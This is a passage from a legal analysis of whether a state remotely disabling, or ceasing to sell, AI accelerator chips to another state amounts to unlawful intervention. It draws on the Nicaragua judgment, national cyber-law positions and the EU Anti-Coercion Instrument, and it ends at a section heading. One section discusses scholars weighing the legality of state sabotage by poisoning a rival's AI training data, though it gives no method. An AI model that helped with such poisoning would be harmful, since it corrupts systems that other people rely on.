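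When a threat states its condition, there is much less room to dispute that it is linked to a demand. President Trump's August 2025 post about digital taxes and chip exports contained both the demand and the threat, and any country with a digital tax could tell that it applied to them. Proving the link would still not settle whether the threat was unlawful intervention, because he was threatening to restrict future exports. A country relying on the rights threshold would have to show that a trade commitment entitled it to the chips.

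A may also present a condition as a benefit, for example by offering to renew B's expiring licences once B drops the rival. Whether this is a threat depends on what B was entitled to expect. If renewal had been automatic for five years and A introduced the condition only when the rival appeared, refusing to renew would take away something B had reasonably relied on. If B had bought a two-year licence and both sides always expected to negotiate a new one, A has a stronger case that it is bargaining. Helal thinks it impossible to separate rewards from penalties in many campaigns of pressure, which is one reason he would judge each campaign as a whole.

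### Proving the link between threat and demand

To prove extortion, B must connect the harm to the demand. B must also show that the threat is attributable to A, because the rule binds only states. A sales manager who warns that the licences will lapse may be protecting the company's market share, so B would need evidence that A's government directed or controlled the warning. An official order to the manufacturer would be especially useful evidence.

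A's choice of targets can also reveal its purpose. If the only chips that stopped belonged to the rival's customers, A would find it hard to deny a connection with B's contract, whereas B would struggle to show one if A had disabled the same model of chip in twenty countries after engineers found a dangerous fault. According to the CCDCOE collection, New Zealand accepts that coercive intention can sometimes be inferred from an operation's effects. However, effects alone would rarely show which concession A wanted.

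The timing of a shutdown can help show whether it was meant to extract a concession, but it can also mislead. A shutdown the day after B signs with the rival could be an attempt to make B cancel, or it could be retribution, which the Tallinn Manual does not count as coercion. An invitation to talks is weak evidence either way. The African Union presumes that offers to negotiate are not coercive, but a letter that proposes talks and also gives a date for disabling the chips is more than an offer to negotiate.

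B can try to clear up the doubt by asking A in writing what it would take to restore the chips. If A replies that they will work again when the rival's contract ends, A has stated the missing demand on the record.

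## Shutdown without a demand, as loss of control

In the silent shutdown, State A disables 45,000 of State B's chips without making a threat or seeking a concession, so this is not coercion-as-extortion. B can still call the shutdown coercive if one state can coerce another by depriving it of control over a decision, which Milanovic calls coercion-as-control.

The usual wording comes from *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise. Under its definition, interference is intervention only if it is coercive, whether by force, dictation or some other means, and so deprives the target state of "control over the matter in question". "Interference pure and simple is not intervention". Police can similarly take away a person's control without making a demand. An officer who freezes a suspect's bank account may ask for nothing and give no warning, yet the suspect can no longer spend the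 money, whereas someone facing a blackmailer can still refuse to pay.

### Why election tampering and support for rebels fit

Governments already treat some acts as intervention even though nobody makes a demand. Suppose a foreign agency changes the vote totals in B's election. It hopes B's officials won't notice, because they would then annul the result and hold the vote again. The tampering replaces the voters' decision with the agency's without pressuring anyone in B to decide differently.

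Support for rebels is an older example. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated American funding of the contras as intervention, without relying on any American demand. A state that pays an armed group to fight another government weakens that government's authority over its own territory, whether or not it demands anything in return. Milanovic adds the example of recognising a breakaway region as independent before it meets the legal conditions for statehood.

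Election tampering may be coercive for another reason. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, describes coercion as getting a target state to do what the foreign power wants, through threats, force or manipulating how the target makes decisions. On this account, hacking election technology is always coercive, because the foreign power is trying to make the state do something it would not otherwise do.

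Wheatley's account works well for elections, where the foreign power usually wants a particular result. It is harder to apply to the silent shutdown, because B would have to show what A wanted it to do. B could say that A wanted it to stop assessing taxes. But almost any loss of control can be described as making a state stop doing something, so if that answer is enough, Wheatley's account differs little from Milanovic's.

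Under the extortion model, the threatened harm can be of any kind. The control model involves no demand, so B must prove that the shutdown itself takes away B's control over a matter that B may decide freely.

### Governments that accept loss of control

In a May 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, the UK's then Attorney General, Suella Braverman, said that coercion includes forcing a state into a particular act or omission but can be broader. In her view, an intervention can be unlawful if it deprives a state of its "freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely. She said governments should be ready to consider a disruptive cyber operation coercive even if nobody can identify a specific course of conduct that the target was forced into or prevented from taking. Lawfare describes this as an expanded interpretation of the non-intervention rule.

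Braverman gave examples from four sectors: energy, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes. Two come very close to the silent shutdown: causing hospital computer systems to stop working, and disrupting the networks that control a state's basic ability to raise and distribute revenue, for instance through taxation. Whether each case is unlawful depends on its facts, including the scale and effect of the operation. Her examples are also partly circular, because they concern covert operations that "coercively" restrict or interfere with these services, and coercion is the element that B has to prove. Even so, it would be odd to put hospital computers on the list if stopping them without a demand could never be coercive.

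Australia's 2020 position, in the CCDCOE collection, similarly defines coercive means as those that "effectively deprive" a state of the ability to control, decide upon or govern inherently sovereign matters. Its examples include intervention in the fundamental operation of a parliament or in the stability of a country's financial system. A later Australian text, in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database of national policies, also covers means that "are intended to deprive" the state of that ability. This addition matters if B's engineers block the shutdown command in time, because A would still have intended to deprive B of that ability.

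For cyber activity to count as unlawful intervention, New Zealand requires both a significant effect on a sovereign matter, such as taxation, and an intention to deprive the target state of control over such matters. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) gives examples of what might qualify, including cyber activity that deliberately causes a significant loss of function in a healthcare or financial system. The government does not say that the attacker must also demand something.

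Canada's definition combines the two models. *International Law applicable in cyberspace*, a 2022 statement by Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, defines coercive effects as those that "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome on" the target. Its example of coercion without a demand is an operation that disables an election commission days before a vote, stops many citizens from voting and influences the result.

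Several other governments give examples that fit the control model. According to the CCDCOE collection, Costa Rica's examples include ransomware attacks that cripple public services "or simply" interfere with a state's ability to run them, and Ireland's include operations that seriously compromise healthcare systems. Italy uses narrower wording and refers to compelling a state to take or abandon a specific action. Israel describes a similar test, with a high threshold, as the traditional understanding. Yet Israel also regards manipulating another country's election results as a clear violation, which is hard to explain under that test without something like Wheatley's account.

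More governments have since taken positions, but their statements do little to settle what loss of control means. In a 2026 statement at the United Nations, the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counted over 100 states that had published views on international law in cyberspace, individually or collectively. New Zealand's 2025 revision of its 2020 text focused instead on collective countermeasures, the duty to stop harmful activity from one's territory, and the law of armed conflict. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand and South Korea also published positions in 2025. Thailand affirmed that sovereignty applies in full to what states do in cyberspace, and South Korea affirmed that no state may intervene in another's domestic affairs.

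*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) asserts that countries have a right to choose their AI technologies, products and services independently. It also calls on states not to sabotage each other's critical infrastructure by cyber means, and names finance, public services and e-government among the sectors that need protection. B could cite the paper to show that a leading AI power regards these as matters for each country. But the paper presents its points as propositions, and doesn't define coercion or say when a shutdown would break the existing rule.

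### What B loses, function by function

Whether A has taken control of a policy or only put an asset out of action depends on what the chips were doing. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, similarly distinguishes the physical target of an operation from the reserved domain. An attack on a port is not intervention if the attackers only want a ransom, but it may be if they want to force the country to change its trade practice.

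**Tax assessment** is probably B's best case. B's parliament decides who pays what, and the tax office needs its software to carry out that decision. Suppose the software assesses 100,000 returns a day and officials can assess 5,000 by hand. After a six-week shutdown, about four million returns would be waiting. If the government could not raise the money for its budget, A would have taken some of B's control over fiscal policy. The case would be weaker if employers already deducted most of the tax from wages, because the revenue would keep arriving and B would mainly have lost a convenient way to check it.

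**Hospital triage** is a less clear case than its place on the British list suggests. B's health policy is to treat the most urgent patients first, and nurses can still follow it without the software. If they do so nearly as well as the software did, B has lost a useful tool but still controls the policy. If B has closed wards and cut staff because it relied on the software, hospitals may have to turn patients away, and A has then restricted the essential care itself. B's staffing decisions would have made the harm worse, but A would still have caused it by sending the command.

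**The national language model** is the hardest of the government's systems to classify. Schmitt includes language policy in the reserved domain, so B has the right to decide it. How much control B has lost depends on how broadly one describes "the matter in question". B can still teach its languages in schools, fund broadcasters and publish dictionaries, so it has not lost control of language policy as a whole. But if the matter is whether B has a national model, A may have made that decision for B.

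B might still be able to train the model, but more slowly. A training run that would take 30 days on all 50,000 chips would take about 300 days on the remaining 5,000, if they were equally powerful and worked together equally well. Schmitt's test for coercion is whether a reasonable state in B's position would still consider the option viable. A delay of nine months might not be coercive under that test, but it could be if the remaining chips were also the only ones available for the hospitals.

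**Shutting down a private firm's chatbot** usually deprives the firm of an asset but takes no power from the state. Suppose the command also stops 300 chips on which a shop in B runs its customer service. The shop loses money and its customers wait longer, but B's government keeps every power it had. The answer could change if the firm carried out a public policy, for example by running the only system through which citizens claimed unemployment benefits. It could also change if A disabled the chips of every private AI company in B, because that would defeat B's policy of leaving AI to the market.

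The four governments whose definitions centre on control set no minimum duration. Braverman refers to overall scale and effect, and Milanovic would also use a threshold of severity, under which changing the tally across a country is much more serious than hacking one voting machine. Duration is part of severity, but a short outage can do lasting damage if the decision cannot wait. Disabling the tax software for a weekend leaves a backlog the office can clear, but disabling an election commission on polling day may decide who governs for years, and an hour without triage software during a major accident may lead to deaths. A temporary loss should therefore be enough if it is too late for B to make or carry out the decision once its chips work again.

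B need not know at the time that A is responsible, or even that anything has happened. A might slow the tax office's chips by half for a year while B's engineers blame bad software. Milanovic rejects any requirement that the target know, because it would excuse the most successful operations, which nobody detects. He would also count failed attempts, by analogy with a case in which the police foil a foreign plot to overthrow the government.

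### Whether A must intend the loss

Intent is seldom in doubt when A makes a demand, but in a silent shutdown it may decide the case.

Suppose A's cabinet approves the shutdown command in order to end B's language-model project. This meets even a strict intent requirement, because A wants to override B's decision to pursue it. Since A has said nothing, B may have to infer A's intention from the effects, which New Zealand sometimes allows. A shutdown that stopped only the training chips would be fairly good evidence of that intention.

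Suppose B rents its hospital computing from a local cloud company, and A disables that company's chips to punish it for smuggling. Schmitt gives a comparable example in which spies steal vaccine research. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down temporarily to check their data, which delays the vaccine, although the spies never wanted a delay. Schmitt would not call such an operation intervention, because the state behind it did not seek to deprive the other state of a choice.

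The cloud company's case is harder if A had seen its customer list. A would then have known that the hospitals would almost certainly lose their software, even if that was not its aim. National criminal laws often treat a result that someone knows to be practically certain as intended, and there is good reason to do the same here. Otherwise A could disable any public service that B had handed to a contractor and say it was only punishing the contractor.

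A could also shut down chips by accident. For example, an official might enter the wrong range of serial numbers when sending the command to B's chips, so that 8,000 chips in State C stop as well. If intervention requires intent, A would not have intervened in C's affairs, however much harm it did. That would not change merely because an AI system had chosen the targets. Schmitt argues that using an autonomous tool does not by itself show a lack of intent, since people program such tools and decide to use them. But people can do both without intending every consequence.

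One argument for requiring intent is that governments generally regard intervention as worse than a simple breach of sovereignty, yet without the requirement, intervention might sometimes be easier to prove than the breach. The rule against intervention would also extend to unrelated disputes. Milanovic gives the example of factory smoke that drifts across a border and forces the neighbouring government to protect its population. The neighbour has to do something it would not otherwise have done, but it would be strange to say that anyone had coerced it.

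However, requiring intent would leave C to bear the harm from A's mistake unless C could rely on another rule. It would also let A excuse itself easily by denying intent, especially if its orders are secret. Costa Rica does not require intent, and accepts that an intention to coerce, coercive methods or coercive effects can each be sufficient. Australia's later wording could similarly cover an actual loss of control that nobody intended, although Australia does not say so directly. Milanovic thinks that state practice does not yet settle the question, but he leans towards requiring intent.

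That seems the better view if C can claim compensation for a breach of its sovereignty. C would then have a remedy for the accident, and the more serious finding of unlawful intervention would apply only to states that meant to take a decision away from another government.

### Sabotage of a rival's AI data

The closest published legal analysis of an attack on a rival's AI programme concerns the programme's data. In a post from the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a series linked to the US military academy at West Point, the American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI, for example by corrupting training data so that the resulting model learns the wrong things (data poisoning). They stress that they do not recommend such operations.

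Corn and Jensen think data poisoning would probably not amount to a use of force. On intervention, they give more weight to the intended outcome than to the corruption of the data. An operation may be coercive if its purpose is to control what China does or to take away "some protected prerogative". Whether the data is public or private may affect whether the operation concerns China's reserved domain, but has little bearing on whether it is coercive. The answer also depends on how valuable the data is at that stage of development, and there is little or no state practice to go on. They conclude that precisely designed operations might slow China's progress without breaking any rule of international law.

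Their test again makes A's purpose central when the shutdown is silent. Stopping one experimental training run for a few days might only slow B down, but permanently disabling the chips to keep B from having a national model would look like depriving B of a choice. A shutdown is also blunter than poisoning one project's data, because it stops everything else on the same chips. If A knew that those chips also ran the tax office's systems, it would be hard to present the shutdown as the kind of precise operation Corn and Jensen have in mind.

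The post also describes an episode from the early 1980s. By its account, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with secretly altered software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. This resembles a hidden off-switch more closely, because the Soviet Union was relying on foreign technology that its supplier's government had prepared for sabotage. The post treats such episodes as evidence that states have long used sabotage in peacetime, and it finds no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in every case. But secret practice is weak evidence of what the law permits, because a government that hides or denies an operation is not claiming a right to carry it out.

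Their broader conclusion, that no other rule would prohibit a carefully designed operation, also depends on whether remote cyber operations can breach sovereignty. Corn had earlier co-written an article that Schmitt cites for the view that they do not breach it as such. Most governments that have addressed the question disagree, and they would have to consider the sabotage's effects on Chinese territory before calling it lawful.

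### Sovereignty as a fallback

If B cannot prove coercion, it may still argue that the shutdown violated its territorial sovereignty. According to Schmitt, a remote operation can do this by causing sufficiently serious effects on another state's territory or by interfering with functions that belong only to governments. Schmitt considers intent unnecessary, and Canada expressly counts unintended consequences, so State C could invoke this rule after the serial number mistake.

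Governments disagree about how serious the effects on territory must be to count as a violation. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view covers at least a permanent loss of function and damage that requires physical repair or replacement. France went much further in 2019, claiming that any effect a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means is a breach. New Zealand requires significant harmful effects and would consider their scale, the operation's objective and the nature of the target. Global Affairs Canada takes a similar approach and says an operation is probably not a violation if it only makes the victim restart a machine or reinstall its operating system.

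A disabling command falls between these examples. If it blows fuses inside the chips, B has to replace the chips, and most of these governments would probably find a breach. If A can reverse the command, the chips are physically intact, but they stay disabled until A authorises them to work again, and B cannot fix them by reinstalling software. If B has to buy new chips to keep its hospitals running, it is in much the same position as if A had destroyed the old ones. Refusing to renew a licence is less clearly a breach of B's sovereignty, because A then sends nothing into B's territory.

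Interference with governmental functions requires no physical damage or permanent loss. Canada lists tax collection and health care among these functions, and gives the example of an operation that puts patients at risk by blocking access to their records. B would therefore have a claim over the shutdown of its tax and hospital systems even if all the chips worked again a week later, provided the harm was significant. Running the language model is probably not an inherently governmental function, because companies can build language models too, even though language policy may be for B alone to decide. For the shutdown of the model, B would have to rely on the effects on its territory.

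The change of rule helps B most in the case of the shop with the chatbot. A claim based on territorial effects doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so B could complain about a lasting loss of the shop's chips even though A had not affected any public policy. Such a claim does depend on where the chips are. If B's tax software ran in a data centre in another country, that country could complain about effects on its own territory, but Schmitt considers it unsettled whether B could complain of interference with its governmental functions.

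None of this helps against a government that shares the British view. Braverman argued that a prohibition must be clearly established before it binds states, and that the general concept of sovereignty is not a sufficient or clear basis for a separate rule on cyber conduct. B could still challenge an intentional shutdown of its hospitals or tax office as intervention, since both resemble examples on her list. But B would probably have no claim under either rule for the shop's chips, and C might have none for the 8,000 chips that A disabled by mistake. Milanovic points out that rejecting the sovereignty rule gives governments a reason to define coercion more loosely, so that the intervention rule covers more harmful conduct.

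## Why economic pressure has usually not counted as intervention

In the sales stop, State A forbids its firm to sell State B any new chips but leaves the installed ones running. This is close to the aid cuts, tariff increases and embargoes that governments already use to change each other's policies. Most governments regard such measures as lawful unless they break a specific promise. The main judicial authority for this view is a single sentence in the Nicaragua judgment.

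### Nicaragua's economic complaint

Nicaragua complained mainly about three American measures. The first was the end of economic aid, which had totaled more than $100 million between July 1979 and January 1981. Congress had made the aid conditional on the president certifying that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries. The United States certified this in September 1980, suspended the aid the following January, and decided on 1 April 1981 that it could no longer certify this. Nicaragua's finance minister put the cost at more than $36 million a year.

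The second measure was the 90 per cent cut in the sugar quota in September 1983. Sugar sold to the United States under the quota fetched a preferential price, and the minister estimated the loss at $15 million to $18 million. The third was the embargo of 1 May 1985, which banned all trade between the two countries, closed American ports to Nicaraguan ships and barred Nicaraguan aircraft from flying to or from the United States. Nicaragua also accused the United States of opposing or blocking loans to it at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

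Nicaragua called these measures an "indirect" form of intervention. Its lawyers conceded that some of them were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation. They said the United States was damaging Nicaragua's economy to make its government accept American political demands. They had some evidence of that aim, since a presidential report to Congress in April 1985 acknowledged that American policy had "consistently sought to achieve changes in Nicaraguan government policy and behavior".

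The International Court of Justice held in one sentence that economic measures of the kind Nicaragua complained of did not violate the customary rule against intervention. It gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the measures fell outside the rule because they were not coercive, because they were not severe enough, or on some other ground. The passage also carelessly dates the sugar cut to April 1981, although the judgment elsewhere twice gives the correct date of September 1983. Milanovic thinks the most likely explanation for the ruling is that states openly disagreed about economic coercion when they negotiated the General Assembly's resolutions on intervention.

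### The 1956 treaty

The embargo was still unlawful, because it breached the Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation that the two countries had signed in 1956. Nicaragua also argued that a treaty of friendship forbids unfriendly acts in general, which would have covered nearly everything the United States had done. The Court rejected this argument because the treaty protected friendship in the specific fields it dealt with, "not friendship in a vague general sense".

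In this part of the judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a state may stop trading when it likes unless it has an obligation to continue. The United States had such an obligation under the treaty, which guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation and which either side could leave only on one year's written notice. The United States gave notice on the same day that it declared the embargo, so the guarantee still had a year to run. The Court found, by twelve votes to three on each point, that the embargo contradicted the guarantee and that so abrupt an end to trade was an act calculated to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

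The Court did not find that the other measures defeated the treaty's purpose. The sugar cut was not severe enough to do so. Aid was voluntary, so ending it could defeat that purpose only in exceptional circumstances, and Nicaragua must have known from the American legislation that payment depended on the President's view of its conduct. The Court found too weak a link between the treaty and the dispute over international loans.

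| American measure | Loss, by Nicaragua's estimate | Rule against intervention | 1956 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of economic aid, 1981 | More than $36 million a year | No breach | No breach |
| 90 per cent cut in sugar quota, 1983 | $15 million to $18 million | No breach | No breach |
| Total trade embargo, 1985 | No separate estimate in the judgment | No breach | Breach |

The treaty also allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, and President Reagan had declared Nicaragua an extraordinary threat to national security. Because the text said "necessary" rather than what a party "considers necessary", the Court judged necessity for itself. It saw no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, after four years in which they had stayed the same and the United States had consistently criticised them.

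A commercial treaty may therefore protect a country that imports chips against a sudden stop in supply where the rule against intervention does not. But this protection is limited. If the United States had given notice in 1984 that it was ending the treaty and waited a year, the treaty would no longer have prohibited the embargo.

### Two readings of one sentence

Lawyers can read the Court's sentence on economic pressure broadly, as a ruling that such measures never amount to intervention, or narrowly, as a ruling that the measures in that case did not.

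Good arguments support the broad reading. A total embargo is about the most extreme refusal to trade possible, and a superpower imposed this one on a small country that it was also fighting through the contras. The Court had no doubt that American support for the contras was meant to coerce the government. If the embargo was not intervention even then, it is hard to name a trade measure that would be. The broad reading is also consistent with the Court's view that states may normally stop trading when they like.

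The Court's wording weakens the broad reading, under which economic pressure is never intervention. The Court limited its sentence to the action "here complained of", when it could easily have excluded all economic pressure. It had also relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration as evidence of customary law, and the Declaration lists economic measures first among the means by which a state may not coerce another. The broad reading would leave the word "economic" in the Declaration without effect.

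The narrow reading is therefore the better one, but its supporters have to explain which facts made the measures lawful. They can point out that aid is a gift, that a sugar quota at a preferential price is a favour, and that the embargo closed one market but left Nicaragua free to look for others. These distinctions are sensible, but the Court drew none of them, so anyone who relies on them is guessing at the judges' reasons.

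The narrow reading doesn't help a target state much either. The state can still claim that some economic pressure is unlawful intervention, but it must show that its case is worse than Nicaragua's. It could try to show that it had nowhere else to buy. It could also argue that a remote shutdown is different in kind, because the United States only refused to give aid, buy or sell and did not switch off anything Nicaragua already owned. Whether that difference decides the case of installed chips depends on how much weight the law gives to dependence on a supplier.

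### Resolutions at the United Nations

Developing countries have spent decades trying to establish through the General Assembly that economic pressure is unlawful. The Assembly's resolutions call such pressure "unilateral coercive measures", which broadly means sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's authorization. Western governments have generally opposed these resolutions. In June 2025, for example, the Assembly voted 116 to 51, with six abstentions, to create an annual international day against unilateral coercive measures, and most of the opponents were Western states and their allies.

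Votes alone do not create a customary rule, even with a majority of that size, and state practice is evidence against one. A substantial number of states constantly use sanctions and maintain that they are lawful, which in Milanovic's view would seem to defeat any attempt to derive a ban from custom. He is uneasy with this result because he doubts that it fits any principled account of coercion. States that support the resolutions do not always show restraint themselves. China votes for them, yet it put heavy informal pressure on Lithuania's trade in 2021 after a quarrel over Taiwan.

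Still, the votes make it difficult to argue that states in general accept economic coercion as lawful, since most governments have repeatedly objected to it. But states have long disagreed on the question, and a state accused of intervention will usually argue that no clear prohibition has formed.

### The embargo on Cuba

The American embargo on Cuba has lasted more than half a century. It is meant to change the nature of Cuba's government, so it plainly concerns a matter in Cuba's reserved domain, and it has caused severe hardship. If economic pressure alone could be unlawful intervention, the embargo would be one of the strongest candidates.

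Every year since 1992, with one interruption during the pandemic, the General Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. In October 2024 the vote was 187 to 2, with one abstention. A year later, after an American campaign against the resolution, it was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions. The resolution's preamble mentions non-intervention alongside the sovereign equality of states and freedom of trade.

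Not all those votes mean that a government considers the embargo intervention. Much of the resolution concerns the reach of American law into other countries, above all the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which exposes foreign companies to lawsuits in the United States for dealing in property that Cuba confiscated. European governments have objected chiefly to this effect on their own firms. The European Union, in explaining its members' votes, has in the past described American trade policy towards Cuba as fundamentally a bilateral issue. A government can consistently think that the United States is free to stop trading with Cuba but not to punish a Spanish hotel company for doing business there.

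The comparison suggests that other governments may object most strongly to chip export restrictions when A tries to get them to take part. A ban on its own firm's sales to B resembles the core of the embargo. If A also threatened to penalise third countries' companies for selling accelerators to B, even states that had accepted the ban itself would object.

### The blockade of Qatar

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt closed their airspace to Qatar, disrupted its trade and expelled its nationals. There was also a threat to dig a canal across Saudi territory that would have made Qatar an island. Later that month the four states issued thirteen demands, including that Qatar shut a Turkish military base, break off contact with their opposition figures, pay compensation for losses its policies had allegedly caused, and align its military, political, social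 and economic policies with those of its neighbours.

The blockade of Qatar tied pressure to demands far more explicitly than anything in the Nicaragua case. The demand that Qatar align its policies came close to requiring it to give up having policies of its own. But no court ruled on whether the blockade was intervention. Qatar refused the demands and found other suppliers and routes, and the blockade ended in January 2021 with the demands unmet.

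When Qatar took the airspace closures to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, the four states pleaded countermeasures, arguing that the closures were excused because Qatar had first broken its own obligations to them. The closures would have needed an excuse whatever the law on economic pressure, because aviation treaties gave Qatar's aircraft rights of passage. The plea therefore does not show that the four governments thought a refusal to trade needed one.

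Campaigns that mix different kinds of measures, like the one against Qatar, are common, and they make economic pressure hard to judge as a category. Some of the measures against Qatar broke treaties, the expulsions raised human rights questions, and others were ordinary refusals to deal with a disliked neighbour. A court could hold several of them unlawful without deciding whether economic pressure can be intervention.

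### The European Union's instrument against coercion

The most direct statement that trade restrictions can be unlawful intervention now comes from a Western source, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It sets out how the Union may respond when another country uses trade or investment to pressure it or one of its members. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, officials first discussed the idea after the first Trump administration put tariffs on European steel and aluminium and threatened sanctions over the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate trigger.

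Under Article 2, economic coercion exists where a country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes in its "legitimate sovereign choices". This definition treats coercion as extortion. It includes omissions, so a refusal to renew chip licences could qualify, but it excludes measures that are not intended to change a decision.

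The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then weigh five things:

- how intense, severe, frequent, long-lasting and broad the measure is, and how much pressure it creates;
- whether the other country is engaged in a pattern of such interference, including against third countries;
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty;
- whether the other country is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised;
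- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication.

The instrument's preamble links this to general international law. It quotes the Friendly Relations Declaration's ban on economic coercion and treats it as binding custom. Under the preamble, coercion by trade or investment restrictions is wrongful if it seeks something that the target is not legally obliged to do and that falls within its sovereignty, and if it reaches "a certain qualitative or quantitative threshold". The preamble gives no figure for this threshold, which depends on the aims and the means, much as in the severity approach that Milanovic favours.

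If a foreign measure is an internationally wrongful act, the Union may respond with countermeasures, which can include suspending its own trade obligations to the country responsible. If the measure is merely unfriendly, the Union's response must stay within those obligations. The drafters evidently expected some coercive measures to be merely unfriendly, because Article 8 lets the Union suspend obligations only "insofar as" the foreign measure is wrongful. A finding of economic coercion under the instrument is therefore not automatically a finding of unlawful intervention.

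### Greenland and the unused instrument

The clearest test so far came in January 2026, when President Trump announced a tariff on eight European countries, six of them EU members. Fortune (2026) reported that the tariff would start at 10 per cent on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent in June, and remain until they reached a deal for what he called the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland". This fits Article 2 very closely, because Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, which has no duty to sell it, and Trump's post stated both the threat and the condition for lifting it.

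President Macron of France wanted to activate the instrument. But governments chose at an emergency meeting the next day to try diplomacy first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). The Sénat's *L’instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026), a briefing note from the French parliament's upper house, records that Trump suspended the tariffs on 21 January after opening talks with the secretary general of NATO. The Union never formally found that the threat was coercion.

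European leaders objected mostly on political grounds. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that Macron, Chancellor Merz of Germany and Prime Minister Frederiksen of Denmark called the use of trade measures to influence sovereign decisions incompatible with what allies expect of each other. That objection would not help a country that was not an ally. Leaders seeking a quick settlement had good reason to avoid accusing the United States of breaking international law, so their restraint does not prove that they thought the threat lawful. They did, however, pass up an unusually clear opportunity to call it unlawful.

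In November 2026, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, still described the real question as whether member states could agree to use the instrument. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* offers an explanation. It counts 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016, the broadest of which involved seven member states. The Council needs at least 15 to determine that coercion has occurred, so the targets must always persuade governments that have not been hurt and may fear being next. The paper proposes letting the Commission make that determination while governments keep control over any retaliation.

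### Whether Western states have changed their position

The regulation is good evidence that European governments now accept the principle. Ministers from the member states adopted it as binding legislation together with the European Parliament, and its preamble presents the principle as existing law. The Union needs that to be true, because otherwise it could not suspend its trade obligations as a countermeasure against economic coercion that broke no other rule. Having written the principle into their own law, member states will find it awkward to argue later that economic pressure can never be intervention.

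It is less clear how much they have accepted. The Union is one of the heaviest users of sanctions, and the fourth factor on its list seems designed to permit its own practice. A country that restricts trade in the name of human rights, peace or the climate can claim a legitimate concern. The Friendly Relations Declaration makes no such exception and forbids intervention for any reason. Milanovic would also exempt pressure that enforces the target's existing obligations, but a "concern" is much looser than an obligation. A could describe almost any chip restriction as serving international security.

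The European Union has not yet told any country that its trade measures were unlawful intervention under this instrument. There is less evidence from outside Europe that states treat economic coercion as unlawful intervention. In 2023 the leaders of the G7, including the United States, called on all countries to refrain from economic coercion and linked this restraint to respect for sovereignty and the rule of law. They did not call economic coercion intervention or say when it becomes unlawful.

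The evidence now supports the narrow reading of Nicaragua more than it did in 1986. At least 27 Western states are now committed to the view that some economic pressure is unlawful, although they have not committed themselves to any example.

### The sales stop

Suppose that A's chips last five years and that B replaces a fifth of them each year. Once sales stop, B loses 9,000 of its 45,000 accelerators from A each year. If B can keep replacing its 5,000 accelerators from other makers but cannot buy more, its working total falls from 50,000 to 41,000 (82 per cent) after one year and to 23,000 (46 per cent) after three.

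In the basic version, A makes no demand and has never promised to keep selling. B's claim of intervention then fails on either reading of *Nicaragua*, because A has stopped selling only one product, and the Court did not find intervention even when the United States stopped all trade. The European definition does not help B either, because A is not seeking any decision from B. The sales stop is retorsion, even if it seriously inconveniences B by the third year.

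A commercial treaty changes this. If A and B had one like the 1956 treaty, which required a year's notice to terminate, A would have to let sales continue during that year, and B could use the time to stock up. A would probably plead national security, and the result would depend heavily on how the treaty worded that exception. If it allowed whatever A "considers necessary", A would have much more discretion than the United States had in 1985. If it required the ban to be necessary in fact, A would need to explain what had changed, especially if it had sold B chips for years while complaining about the same AI projects.

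If A adds that sales will resume once B drops the rival supplier, the case looks much more like intervention and satisfies the European definition. But Nicaragua is still an obstacle for B, because the United States also wanted policy changes in that case and its embargo still did not count as intervention. B would have to argue that the pressure is severe enough to cross a threshold that nobody has fixed. That argument is weak in the first months, when nearly all of B's chips still work, and gets stronger as they fail. Evidence that A had made the same demand of other buyers would help B by showing a pattern.

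B would also face delays if it were a member of the European Union. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a measure, and the Council then has up to about ten weeks to decide. The Commission may take another six months to assess whether a response is justified, and the response may take up to three more months to apply. Together these steps could take roughly 15 months, by which time B would have lost more than 11,000 chips, although the rules allow faster action in some cases.

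Outside the Union, B would have to choose its own reply. It could safely respond with an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending voluntary aid or scientific co-operation with A. If it instead broke a trade agreement with A because it believed the sales stop was intervention, and a tribunal disagreed, B would have acted unlawfully.

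## Whether dependence on foreign hardware makes a cutoff coercive

If State A stops selling chips to State B, B loses the ones it has gradually, as they wear out over five years, whereas a shutdown disables them overnight. Either way, B is left with only the 5,000 accelerators from other makers, and A could describe either act as a decision to stop supplying a foreign customer. If that description is right, a shutdown falls under a state's general freedom to end a trade relationship, which the International Court of Justice affirmed in the Nicaragua case. But if disabling chips already installed in B is an act against B rather than a refusal to supply it, A cannot rely on that freedom.

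### From new orders to installed chips

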